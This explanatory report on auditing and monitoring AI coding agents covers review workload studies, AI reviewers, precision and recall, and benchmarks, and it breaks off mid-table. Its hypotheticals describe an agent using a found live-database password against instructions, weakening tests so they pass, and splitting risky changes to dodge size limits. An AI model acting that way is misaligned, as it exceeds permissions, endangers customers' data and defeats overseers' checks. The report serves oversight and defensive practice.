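# Auditing and monitoring AI systems that build large software

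## What is there to check when AI agents write the software?

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to read files, edit code, run commands and react to the results. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out these actions, sets the agent's permissions and returns the results to the model. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and minutes or hours later the agent submits a change to the program. Earlier AI coding tools mostly suggested a line or a function, which a programmer immediately accepted or rejected. With an agent, the first person to look at the code may be the one who decides whether it goes into the product.

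Auditing and monitoring this work means examining both the code and how the agent produced it. Size makes both harder. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a book-length review of how to evaluate and operate such agents, notes that in a large codebase neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system. The reviewer therefore lacks the necessary evidence unless the surrounding system records it.

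### The refund service

A small program is enough to illustrate most of the checks. An online shop runs a service that sends money back to customers. A member of the support staff enters a payment and an amount, and the service either makes the refund or refuses it. The shop has two rules. For a payment of P dollars with refunds r₁, r₂, … rₙ on it:

- A refund above $500 needs a manager's approval (if rᵢ > 500, a manager has approved refund i).
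- The refunds on one payment may never exceed the amount paid (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ P).

The approval rule applies to each refund separately, and a refund of exactly $500 doesn't need a manager's approval. The limit on the total is harder to enforce, because the service has to track how much it has already refunded on each payment.

Suppose the service can only refund payments in full. Support staff want to issue partial refunds, so a developer asks a coding agent to add that feature, keep both rules, and use only the test database.

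### The path of one change

The agent starts from the developer's instruction and often from a configuration file in the repository (the project's stored code and its history), which holds standing directions for agents. The model requests the refund code, the harness opens the file and returns the text, the model proposes an edit, and the harness makes it. This cycle repeats until the task is done. Along the way, the agent writes tests, short programs that call the service and compare its answer with an expected one. It runs them and fixes what fails. The full sequence of inputs, reasoning, actions and results is called the agent's trajectory.

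When the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, a proposed change that is checked before it is merged into the codebase. The pull request shows the diff (the lines added and removed) and a description, which the agent may also have written. Opening it starts continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of each change. These runs can also check whether the new code breaks existing features and scan it for security weaknesses, as Kumari explains in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*. A person, another model or both then review the change. If they accept it, it joins the shared code, and at the next release it goes to production, the live system that handles customers' money. A cautious team begins with a canary release, in which a small share of the traffic goes to the new version and the team compares it with the old one before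 releasing it more widely.

| Step | What there is to inspect | A question for the refund service |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The request, the configuration file, the permissions granted | Did anyone tell the agent about the $500 rule? |
| Agent loop | The trajectory | Did the agent connect to the live payment database? |
| Edits | The diff | Which lines decide whether money goes out? |
| Tests | The test code and its results | Does any test make two refunds on one payment? |
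| Pull request | The description, the results of the automatic checks | Does the description match the diff? |
| Review | The comments, the decision, the name of the reviewer | Could a refusal have stopped the change? |
| Merge | The exact version that went in | Did this version pass the tests, or an earlier one? |
| Release | Logs of refunds, error rates, complaints | Has any customer got back more than they paid? |

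For the review row, Jarmak distinguishes advisory review, where a reviewer's rejection is recorded but the change can proceed anyway, from an effective gate, where the rejection blocks the next step. An auditor who finds a review comment on every pull request still has to check which kind the company has. For the merge row, a test result applies only to the exact version of the code that was tested. If the agent adds a small fix after the tests have run, the passing result doesn't cover the version that will be released.

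Complete records can also leave many questions unanswered. In Jarmak's opening scenario, the tests pass and a reviewer is looking at a compact diff. That material may not show whether another run would have produced the same result, whether the tests exercised the behaviour that matters, or whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions. Some of the material listed in the rows, especially session logs, exists only if somebody kept it.

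### Product and process

The table mixes questions about the product (whether the code does what people wanted) with questions about the process (whether the agent stayed within its instructions and permissions). The product can be sound when the process fails, and vice versa.

An agent can follow all its instructions and still write faulty code. Suppose one adds partial refunds to a shop's payment service. It uses only the test database, changes only the refund code, runs its tests and describes the change accurately, so a search of its trajectory for forbidden actions would find none. Its new code reuses the old check, which compares each refund with the amount paid. That check was good enough when every refund was a full one, but it ignores earlier partial refunds. A customer who paid $100 can therefore request $60 twice and receive $120.

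Now suppose an agent writes the refund code correctly, so that it adds up the earlier refunds and refuses the second $60. But during the work the test database was down, and the agent found a password for the live database in a settings file and ran its trials there, on real customers' payments. The code passes every test and the finished diff contains no trace of these trials, so a reviewer who reads only the pull request cannot discover them. A wrong comparison in the code does no harm until release, but a command on the live database can do damage before there is a pull request to review. Jarmak discusses a database incident in which a single failure could reach both the primary data and the data needed for recovery, and points out that a warning in the prompt takes away none of an agent's capabilities. An agent told to use the test database could still use the live password if it found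 it, so the password has to be kept out of its reach.

A bad process can spoil the evidence about the product. If the agent weakened a test until it passed, the passing result is much weaker evidence, and an auditor can find this out only from the trajectory or the test file's history. A good process does less to show that the product is correct, as the $120 refund shows.

Process is also harder to put into rules. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) surveys 262 papers on validating AI agents of all kinds and argues that people should judge whole trajectories in context, as well as testing the parts. According to the survey, classical testing assumes that requirements can be stated as explicit properties of inputs and outputs, but a goal like "use tools safely" is only partly specified and depends on the situation. The limit on total refunds can be written as an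 inequality, whereas "be careful with customer data" cannot, although a team can derive some exact rules from it, such as a ban on connections to the live database. The survey also stresses that an agent can take different paths from the same starting point, so one clean run does not show that the next will be clean. A judgement about an agent can also become outdated as its memory, its updates and the surrounding workflow change. That problem was the main concern of only 14 of the 262 papers, compared with 105 for behaviour, though the survey did not grade the papers' quality.

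### Terms for the checks

A *specification* is a statement of what the software must do, in ordinary language or in logic. The two refund rules together form a specification. A specification can be clear and still miss what its writers wanted. For example, the approval rule lets a support worker split a $900 refund into two of $450 without a manager's approval. Code that allows this meets the specification, so checking the code against the rules will not flag it. Only the shop can decide whether the split is acceptable.

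An *oracle* is whatever decides whether an output is correct. It can be an expected value, a reference program or a person. For example, if a customer paid $100 and has already been refunded $60, the software should refuse a request for $50 more, and a test can use that expected refusal as its oracle. The agent's own decision that it has finished is a poor substitute. In Jarmak's measurements of 1,750 trajectories, covering 50 tasks and four models, one model submitted work in every trial, but an external oracle counted only 44% as resolved.

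*Verification* is any method of establishing that code does what it is meant to do. Trying the $50 request and seeing it refused verifies only that one case. The strictest form of verification is a mathematical proof that no sequence of refunds can take the total above P, which covers every case the proof's assumptions allow.

A *runtime monitor* is a program or model that checks behaviour during execution, or soon after, and raises an alert or blocks an action. It can watch the product or the process. In the released refund service, a monitor could hold back any payout that would take the total refunded above the amount the customer paid. While the agent is writing the code, another monitor could block its attempt to open the live database.

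An *audit* is an examination of code, records or checks against stated criteria, carried out separately from the work being examined. For example, someone outside the refund team might check that the manager approved every refund above $500 in the past quarter. They might also compare the commands in twenty agent sessions with the permissions the agent had. A monitor may have to decide in a fraction of a second, using only what it can see at that moment. An auditor has more time and can use several kinds of records, but comes too late to prevent the actions being examined.

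*Precision* and *recall* measure how good a checker is. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of the real faults that it finds. Suppose that a batch of changes contains 20 real faults, and that a checker raises 30 alerts, of which 15 each point to a different real fault:

- precision = correct alerts ÷ all alerts = 15 ÷ 30 = 50%
- recall = real faults found ÷ all real faults = 15 ÷ 20 = 75%

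Neither precision nor recall means much on its own. A checker that flags every line has perfect recall but is useless, and in code with 20 faults, a checker that raises a single correct alert has perfect precision but misses the other 19. Recall is harder to measure because it depends on the faults the checker missed. People can estimate precision by checking which alerts are correct, but to estimate recall they usually have to test the checker on code whose faults they already know.

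### How much of the code this concerns

Companies that publish figures now report that AI writes a very large share of their code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the attribution has gaps and the remaining lines include automatically generated code that no human typed either. Its leaders have publicly said 90% or more, a looser estimate that includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier 90% claim, from 2025.

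In *Cloud Next ‘26*, a post of 22 April, Google's chief executive Pichai (2026) wrote that 75% of the company's new code is "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. He does not explain how Google measures this, or how much of the code comes from agents rather than simpler suggestions. On Alphabet's third-quarter earnings call, he said that teams working on Chrome, Ads and Search shipped 35% more code with 30% fewer errors after adopting a new model, according to *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, a second-hand account in Free Press Journal. The article gives no newer figure for the share of code that is AI-generated.

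All of these figures are self-reported by companies that also sell the models, and they do not measure the same thing, so ranking companies by them makes little sense. Thubron points out in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* that some firms count new code, while others count shipped code or work in which AI merely assisted. Meta's internal targets, which Jacobs reports in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, use two different units. One target is for 55% of code changes in certain groups to be agent-assisted, and the other is for 65% of engineers in some teams to have AI write more than 75% of the code they commit.

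At least one outside measurement is far below the figures from Google and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) cites a January 2026 study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of the US-made Python functions it examined on GitHub. The study does not refute the companies' figures, because it covers one language and a much broader population of programmers.

More than 40% of the pull requests opened on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub's annual report, released that October and described in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). GitHub treats this share as a minimum because it can only count the agents it detects. Agent-started changes are also somewhat more likely to touch several files (87%, against 79% of the rest).

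By September, 90% of pull requests started by AI agents were merged within two weeks, compared with about 86% of other pull requests, according to the summary of GitHub's data in @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*. In February, the rate for agents was 83%, slightly below the rate for the others. Better code, easier tasks or more lenient review could explain the rise, and we can't tell which from the merge rate alone. Anthropic says human code review has become a new bottleneck at the company.

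## Can people keep up with reviewing the code?

Finding defects is only one purpose of having a person review a change. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, also list improving the code, passing on knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes and sharing ownership of the codebase. Someone reviewing the partial-refund change might notice that it ignores earlier refunds, and might also ask whether the service should store a running total or add up past refunds each time. Afterwards, a second person at the shop knows how refunds work. All of this takes hours of a person's week, and agents have made code easier to write without giving people more time to review it.

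### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized company that has several hundred engineers and sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company gave the researchers its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs showing who used the AI coding tools Cursor and Claude Code, and when.

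A simple comparison of AI users with non-users would mislead, because the early adopters were already opening far more pull requests before they had the tools. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's monthly output after adoption with the same developer's output before it. People adopted in different months and 113 of those in the main analysis never did, so the researchers could also subtract whatever changed for everybody at the time. In simplified form, their stricter model is:

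log(pull requests by developer i in month t) = αᵢ + λₜ + β × (1 if i used AI in month t, otherwise 0) + error

Here αᵢ stands for lasting differences between developers, λₜ for anything that affected the whole company that month, and β for the average effect of using AI. Interpreting β as a causal effect requires assuming that adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Their flat output before adoption supports this assumption, but the tools were not randomly assigned.

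The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. He and colleagues estimate that AI use at that level multiplied output by about 1.46. Roughly 12% came when a developer started using the tools, and the rest built up as they used them more. The exact size is uncertain, because two other methods gave smaller average effects, neither significant at the usual 5% level. Whatever the cause, the load on each reviewer roughly doubled, because the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

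| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. An approval without comments doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a good change may need none. But these reviewers had twice as much code to review and commented no more often, so they probably read it less carefully.

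Waiting times fit this account. For the slowest tenth of merged changes, the time from first commit to merge peaked at 66 hours or more during 2025 and then fell. Among changes that received human review with comments, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 earlier. The company caught up by carefully reviewing fewer changes, and late in the period it began using AI review and automatic approval for some changes.

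After the researchers adjusted for author, month and size, AI-authored changes were about as likely as other changes to get a human review. The decline in human review therefore also affected code that people wrote by hand, which went into the same review queue.

### Why flat revert rates are weak evidence

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, declined slightly over the study, and the share that developers merged stayed fairly steady (91% at the start, 85% at the end). He and colleagues take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

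The merge rate is the weaker sign, because a lenient reviewer also keeps it high. Reverts are a better sign, but a fault leads to one only if somebody notices it, traces it to the change that caused it and undoes that change instead of patching it. The faulty refund code could run for months before a customer asked for a second $60. By then other code might depend on it, so the developers would probably patch it rather than revert it. Percentages also hide the harm from a higher volume of changes. If the share of faulty changes stays constant and the company merges three times as many changes, its customers meet three times as many faults.

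The study also had a less reassuring result. At April 2026 levels of AI use, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether developers were clearing old bugs or repairing new AI-written code. They found no sign that developers were especially likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week or two of submitting an AI-authored change. But this check left out fixes by colleagues, and without data on individual files, the researchers couldn't link a fix to the change that made it necessary.

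The company is also far from typical. It set no limits on spending for AI tools, pushed hard for their use and had many new repositories. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect wasn't statistically significant. He and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound for the industry. A firm with mostly old code may see a smaller increase in pull requests, though each could be harder to review. Developers told Newman and colleagues that AI misses important context more often in old codebases.

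### Reviewers elsewhere

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) counted reviews in 2,135 public repositories run by AI developers and compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. The review rate is the share of merged pull requests that a person other than the author reviewed. The comment rate covers only the pull requests that had such a review.

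| Pull requests | Review rate, early 2024 | Review rate, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI use detected | none found | 71% | none found | 1.4 |
| From very high-volume accounts | about 50% | 20% | 1.4 to 2.2 | 0.8 |

Here, unlike at the company, formal review held up for ordinary contributors. The gap between 79% and 71% seems to come from a few busy repositories, since it disappears when each repository is weighted by its number of regular contributors instead of its number of pull requests. The high-volume row also needs to be read with care. It covers 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in some quarter, and the researchers did not check whether AI wrote those pull requests. Among repositories that were active throughout, the review rate for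 these accounts was 44% in June 2026.

The fall in comments is harder to explain away. In pull requests without detected AI use, reviewers are writing somewhat fewer comments on much larger changes. The study's totals imply that comments per reviewed pull request fell from about 1.45 in early 2024 to about 1.10 in June 2026, while the average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 lines to about 600. Some of those lines come from generated files, which may not need discussion. Bodkin and colleagues point out that their method misses a good deal of AI use, so the "no AI" row certainly contains some AI-written code.

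Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, mostly people with heavy review loads, and then collected 2,590 survey answers in July and August 2026. Of those who could compare, 56% said it had become harder to keep up with the volume and pace of reviews since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. In the survey, 35% said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to at least half the time. One interviewee said of code authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". However, 47% of respondents said that descriptions lacking context had become rarer, while 20% said they had become more common.

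Of the developers surveyed, 82% had used AI to help them review code, and large majorities of those asked about its effects said it improved the quality and speed of their reviews. Yet none of the researchers' four measures of AI use and exposure was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty (a correlation of 0.16). The most likely reason is that overloaded reviewers turn to AI for help, so the result doesn't show that the tools are useless. It does suggest that the time saved on each review hasn't been enough to offset the growing amount of code to review. These findings are based on self-reports with a 9% response rate, and the people with the longest queues may have been the most eager to respond or the least able to.

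Some purposes of code review are holding up better than others. In the survey, 71% agreed that their reviewing had moved towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 62% felt that it offered less mentoring than before. Nearly half (49%) saw more cases of authors being unable to explain or justify their own changes, while 26% saw fewer. Authors who never understood their code can pass on little knowledge about it, even when reviewers ask careful questions.

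### Do agents' changes contain more bugs?

Thinner review would matter less if agents made fewer mistakes than people. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, all in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were either about as likely as people's to introduce bugs or less likely, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant.

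That is only partly reassuring. The changes in the sample had already been accepted, so maintainers had filtered out many of the bad ones, and the results don't show what would happen if a team stopped reviewing. Agents also worked mainly on repetitive, well-structured tasks, and the data end in November 2025, before most of the models that developers now use were released. The agents also differed widely. In the full dataset, projects merged 90% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex but only 38% of those from Devin, another coding agent.

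*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises several studies of how people review agents' work. In one, Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. In another, Duma and colleagues found that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review, and that people who do take part are often steering the agent instead of judging the result independently. At He and colleagues' company, the number of review rounds didn't differ, but AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge.

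### Should a person review every change?

According to Newman and colleagues, guidelines from OWASP, which publishes security advice, and from Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a Linux operating system, require human review of all pull requests. At the other extreme, the company StrongDM includes the line "Code must not be reviewed by humans" in its instructions to its agents. A more moderate alternative requires human review only for changes that carry enough risk.

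The best argument for reviewing everything is that nobody reliably knows in advance which change is dangerous. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken the way almost everyone views their mail. The team realised this only after the code was merged. If someone reviewed that change, they missed the fault too, which would also make the example evidence of the limits of review. Reading ordinary changes also keeps people able to judge difficult ones. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a programming library with AI help did worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. A team that reads only its payment code may slowly stop understanding the other code it depends on.

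Requiring a person to approve every change doesn't ensure that they read it. About half of all pull requests at He and colleagues' company got a human approval and no comment. Reviewers under pressure can comply with the rule by approving faster.

Bodkin and colleagues would therefore test understanding directly, starting with the companies that build the most advanced AI. Under their proposal, independent auditors choose a piece of work, study it and call in the people responsible at short notice. Those people must explain its design and behaviour without help from AI. If they can't, the company holds back any release that depends on the work until they can. At the shop, an auditor could ask where in the code the service refuses a second $60 refund on a $100 payment. That tests understanding better than asking whether the service refuses it, which anyone who knows the rules could answer.

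Auditors could sample the work instead of examining all of it. If a share f of the pieces would fail and the auditors pick n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99% chance takes 17 audits if 25% of the pieces would fail, and 90 audits if 5% would. No company has tried the scheme, and it needs auditors about as expert as the staff they question. It might reveal that a team is losing its understanding of the code, but it could not replace the daily work of finding faults.

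The argument for reviewing by risk is that reviewers have limited time. The median respondent to Newman and colleagues' survey spends six to ten hours a week on reviews. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours for 32 changes, which allows 15 minutes each. If the number of changes doubles, each gets seven and a half minutes, whether it corrects a spelling mistake or alters code that moves money. If 48 of the 64 changes are routine enough to skip human review, the other 16 get half an hour each.

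Which side is right depends on whether a team can correctly identify the routine changes, and on how many faults get through when only tests and fallible AI reviewers check them. Neither He and colleagues nor Newman and colleagues measured either one. Still, where volume has doubled, people have already stopped carefully reviewing everything. Choosing in advance what to skip seems better than leaving that choice to tired reviewers as they approve each change.

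### How review by risk works

A team can first reduce each reviewer's work. When Newman and colleagues asked which practices helped most, the top choice was having authors review their own changes, by hand or with AI, before sending them to anyone else (27% put it in their top two). Giving reviewers more context on the author's intent came next, with 26%. Some teams also block pull requests above a certain size. This limit takes effort to maintain because changes tend to grow. At He and colleagues' company, the median change went from 35 lines to 61. The 239 practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues wanted changes to have a limited scope, a reason that fits the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who answers questions and maintains the code after it is merged. They didn't reject changes merely because AI wrote them.

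Next, the team writes down which changes may skip human review. He and colleagues recommend settling this in advance, and the reason is easy to see: with a release due on Friday, many things start to look low-risk. Reviewers used to go partly by the author, checking a trusted colleague's work less strictly. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said this no longer works, because he can't tell how much of the code the colleague actually wrote, so he treats every change like an intern's. Better criteria ask what a change touches and how hard it would be to undo. A program can check much of this from the list of edited files, so the agent that wrote the change doesn't get to grade its own risk. For the refund shop, the list might lead to decisions like these:

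| Change | Who checks it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake on a help page | Automatic checks only | It can't move money and is easy to undo |
| Raise the approval threshold from $500 to $5,000 | The person responsible for refund rules | It adds a single digit but weakens a control on payments |
| Add partial refunds | A reviewer agrees the design first, then reads the code | It adds new behaviour to code that pays customers |
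| Loosen the test of the limit on total refunds | A reviewer who knows the refund code | Later changes will rely on that test |
| Rename a field in forty files | A tool confirms that only the name changed | A person would read it badly |

The threshold and the renamed field show why size alone is a poor guide to risk. Size limits are also easy to get around, because an agent can split a risky feature into five small pull requests. If the rule depends instead on which files a change touches, all five still go to a person, who should see them together.

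For the changes that people do read, review may be most useful before any code is written. One engineering manager in the interviews asks his team to write a short plan that explains the design and the reasons for it, and to keep the plan with the change. A reviewer of the partial-refund plan could ask how the service will know about earlier refunds, and the agent would then build the right check from the start. Tools can also point reviewers to the riskiest lines, though Newman and colleagues warn that this may make people worse at finding faults on their own.

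The list will contain mistakes, so someone has to keep checking the changes it lets through. He and colleagues advise companies to track which code people no longer review. A team can go further by having someone carefully read a random sample of the skipped changes. By the audit formula, if 5% of the skipped changes contain a fault that a careful reader would recognise, a sample of 45 gives a 90% chance of finding at least one. If the reader finds a fault, the team can add that kind of change to the list of changes that people must read.

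## How well does an AI reviewer check AI-written code?

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a proposed change and comments on it, as a colleague would. Often it belongs to the same product that wrote the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 agent-written pull requests with at least one AI review. In 208,145 of them, the same product appeared as author and reviewer. They detected AI reviews on under 9% of the agent-written pull requests they identified. The practice may be more common inside companies. In a survey of engineers and their managers described by Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review what those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

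### From a diff to a comment

Consider the faulty partial-refund change. Its diff adds a field for the amount and a line that calls an existing function, `refund_allowed`. Nothing in the diff looks wrong. A reviewer with access to tools might proceed as follows:

1. It reads the diff and the description, and infers that staff should now be able to refund part of a payment.
2. It searches the repository for `refund_allowed` and opens the file. The function compares the requested amount with the amount paid.
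3. It looks for other code that calls the function and finds that every earlier refund was for the full amount.
4. It forms a suspicion that several partial refunds could add up to more than the payment.
5. It writes a short program that creates a $100 test payment and requests $60 twice. Both refunds go through.
6. It decides whether the finding is worth a developer's time and, if so, posts a comment with the failing example.

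If the service had refused the second $60 refund, the reviewer could have dropped its suspicion without involving anyone else. A reviewer that receives only the diff answers faster, but has to guess what `refund_allowed` does.

For *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 80 engineers check review comments on 200 pull requests and record how much code a reviewer needed to see to make each one. Of the 1,505 valid comments, 754 required only the diff, 518 the rest of the file, and 233 something elsewhere in the repository. A reviewer limited to the diff therefore lacks the evidence for about half of the valid comments.

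Adding more code to the prompt doesn't necessarily help, though. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models with three versions of the same short prompt, and all eight did worse as surrounding code and information about the tests were added. The models couldn't look anything up, so the result concerns context that somebody else selected in advance, whereas the reviewer in step 2 above opens a file to answer a question about one function.

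Search tools can also make a reviewer report too few problems. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues switched Claude Sonnet 4.5 from a plain prompt to the Claude Code harness, its precision rose from 9% to 40%, but its recall fell from 43% to 10%. GPT-5.2 had only 10% precision and 3% recall in the same harness. A model apparently has to learn to review with the tools it is given.

### When is a comment worth making?

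*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI trained and built into its Codex coding models. The reviewer can search the whole repository and run code. An ordinary GPT-5 model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when given these abilities, and training it specifically for review improved the results further.

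Their rule for comments weighs the benefit of a correct warning against the time it takes from the developer:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that a bug would cost the team 60 minutes if it got through, that checking the comment takes 5 minutes, and that a false alarm wastes another 15. With P as the chance that the comment is correct:

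value = 60P − 5 − 15(1 − P) = 75P − 20

At P = 0.8, the comment is worth 40 minutes. It breaks even at P = 20/75, or about 0.27, so under these assumptions a reviewer should report an ordinary bug even when it is more likely wrong than right. Other costs change the answer a great deal (the minutes are invented for illustration):

| Finding | Cost saved | Cost of checking | Cost of a false alarm | Worth a comment if |
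|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 60 | 5 | 15 | P is above 0.27 |
| Spelling mistake in a note beside the code | 5 | 5 | 15 | Never |
| Fault that overpays customers | 600 | 5 | 15 | P is above 0.03 |
| Ordinary bug that takes an hour to confirm | 60 | 60 | 15 | Never |

The spelling mistake isn't worth mentioning even when the reviewer is certain, which matches OpenAI's remark that correct comments about style can have negative value. The situation in the last row also occurs in practice. Trębacz, in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalled dismissing comments on her own code and discovering only after an hour of investigating that Codex was right. A reviewer can save developers time by attaching evidence. A developer can rerun the two $60 refunds in a minute, whereas checking the comment "this function may mishandle totals" could take all afternoon.

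OpenAI accepted lower recall for higher precision, reasoning that developers stop using a noisy tool. Teams can shift the balance in their instructions to the reviewer, and the refund shop should probably ask for more warnings about code that pays out money. The rule depends on the model estimating P well. It also assigns a value of zero to making no comment, so a developer who sees none can't tell whether the reviewer found nothing or found a possible problem that fell just below the threshold.

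### A different checker for training

OpenAI also uses automated checks to help score each attempt when it trains models to write code. No developer has to read these warnings, so checking them takes almost no time and a false alarm matters much less. With 60, 0 and 1 minutes in the formula, a warning becomes worthwhile at about P = 0.016. It is therefore acceptable for a training checker to be oversensitive. The checker can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer at work often has to infer from an incomplete description what a developer wanted.

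Developers would soon switch off a reviewer that used the training settings. The opposite mistake, training with a checker that flags problems only when its confidence is fairly high, is harder to notice. Such a checker would give good scores to many faulty attempts, and training would reinforce them. Trębacz and colleagues also worry that a model trained too hard to score well with one checker would write overly cautious or stylised code. They therefore train the reviewer for developers as a separate task.

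### What OpenAI's own figures show

The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests from people. More than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive.

The 46% is a rough guide to precision, because a developer may agree with a comment but postpone the fix, or let an agent carry out a wrong suggestion. The figure doesn't measure recall, because the 64% of agent-written pull requests that drew no comment may contain faults the reviewer missed.

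To study recall, the share of known issues that a reviewer finds, OpenAI took an earlier reviewer's comments that people had confirmed and ran the newer reviewer on the same code. It varied the limit on how many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) the newer reviewer could use for reasoning. Even with a small fraction of the tokens Codex had used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the known serious issues. Higher limits mainly reduced false alarms. Recall was consistently higher on human-written code than on Codex's code, where it also fell faster as the limit decreased.

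Trębacz and colleagues explain that review takes little work because a single counterexample is enough to show that a change is wrong, while writing a correct change can take a broad search. In the refund service, one pair of $60 refunds is enough to show that the limit can be broken. This helps only when there is a fault to find. To be confident that no sequence of refunds breaks the limit, the reviewer would have to search much more widely.

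The recall test also contains only faults that somebody had already found. Suppose some code has 100 faults, of which an earlier model and its users found 40, and the new reviewer finds 30 of those 40. Its measured recall is 75%, but if it finds none of the other 60, its true recall is 30%. The faults missing from the test are probably harder to find than the known ones, particularly for a reviewer descended from the model that missed them. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the test also can't show whether any new findings are correct unless people check them.

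AI reviewers look less effective in data from outside OpenAI. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, against 56.5% of those from people. AI comments led directly to a related change more often on agent-written code (31%) than on human-written code (25%), the reverse of OpenAI's pattern. But the study counted a change only if it stayed in the merged code, which is stricter than the measure OpenAI describes, and only 928 of its conversations involved an agent reviewing agent-written code. So it isn't clear whether AI reviewers get a better response on agents' code or on people's.

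### Tests with known faults

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measures recall using real bugs in open-source Python projects. The researchers traced each fix back to the pull request that introduced the fault, then asked AI reviewers to review that pull request as if it were new. Their main test has 174 such cases. Because the projects had merged all of these changes, every fault had got past whatever review took place at the time. An AI reviewer that found a third of them would be useful alongside human review, but not good enough to replace it.

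In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) turned 234 comments from human reviewers into tests that fail on the original code and pass once someone has dealt with the comment. An AI tool reviews the code, a separate coding agent revises it using that review, and the test checks whether the revision fixed the problem. A review can find the right problem and still fail if its suggested fix doesn't pass the test. In one case, a human reviewer asked for a text field without a length limit. Claude Code noticed the limit but suggested raising it, so the revised code failed.

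Companies that sell AI reviewers publish tests too, and tend to win them. Augment leads in *We benchmarked 7 AI code review tools on large open-source projects* (Utture, 2025), Tenki leads in its *AI Code Review Benchmark 2026* (2026), which it calls independent, and Qodo leads in its *Benchmarking AI Code Review at Scale*. A vendor can get this result without cheating, because it chooses the bugs, the grading and its competitors' settings. Nakatsugawa (2026), in a post for CodeRabbit titled *CodeRabbitが、初の独立系AIコードレビューベンチマークで首位を獲得*, makes the same complaint about vendors' tests, then reports that CodeRabbit came first in a test run by an outside firm, Martian, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 51.2%.

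The makers of another reviewer, in *OpenCodeReview* (2026), used the comments from AACR-Bench to compare their tool with Claude Code and Codex.

| Test | Who ran it | What counts as a success | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira and colleagues | Nutanix, a cloud software company | The fault that a later fix repaired | About 33% for the best systems, 8% for Google's Gemini Code Assist |
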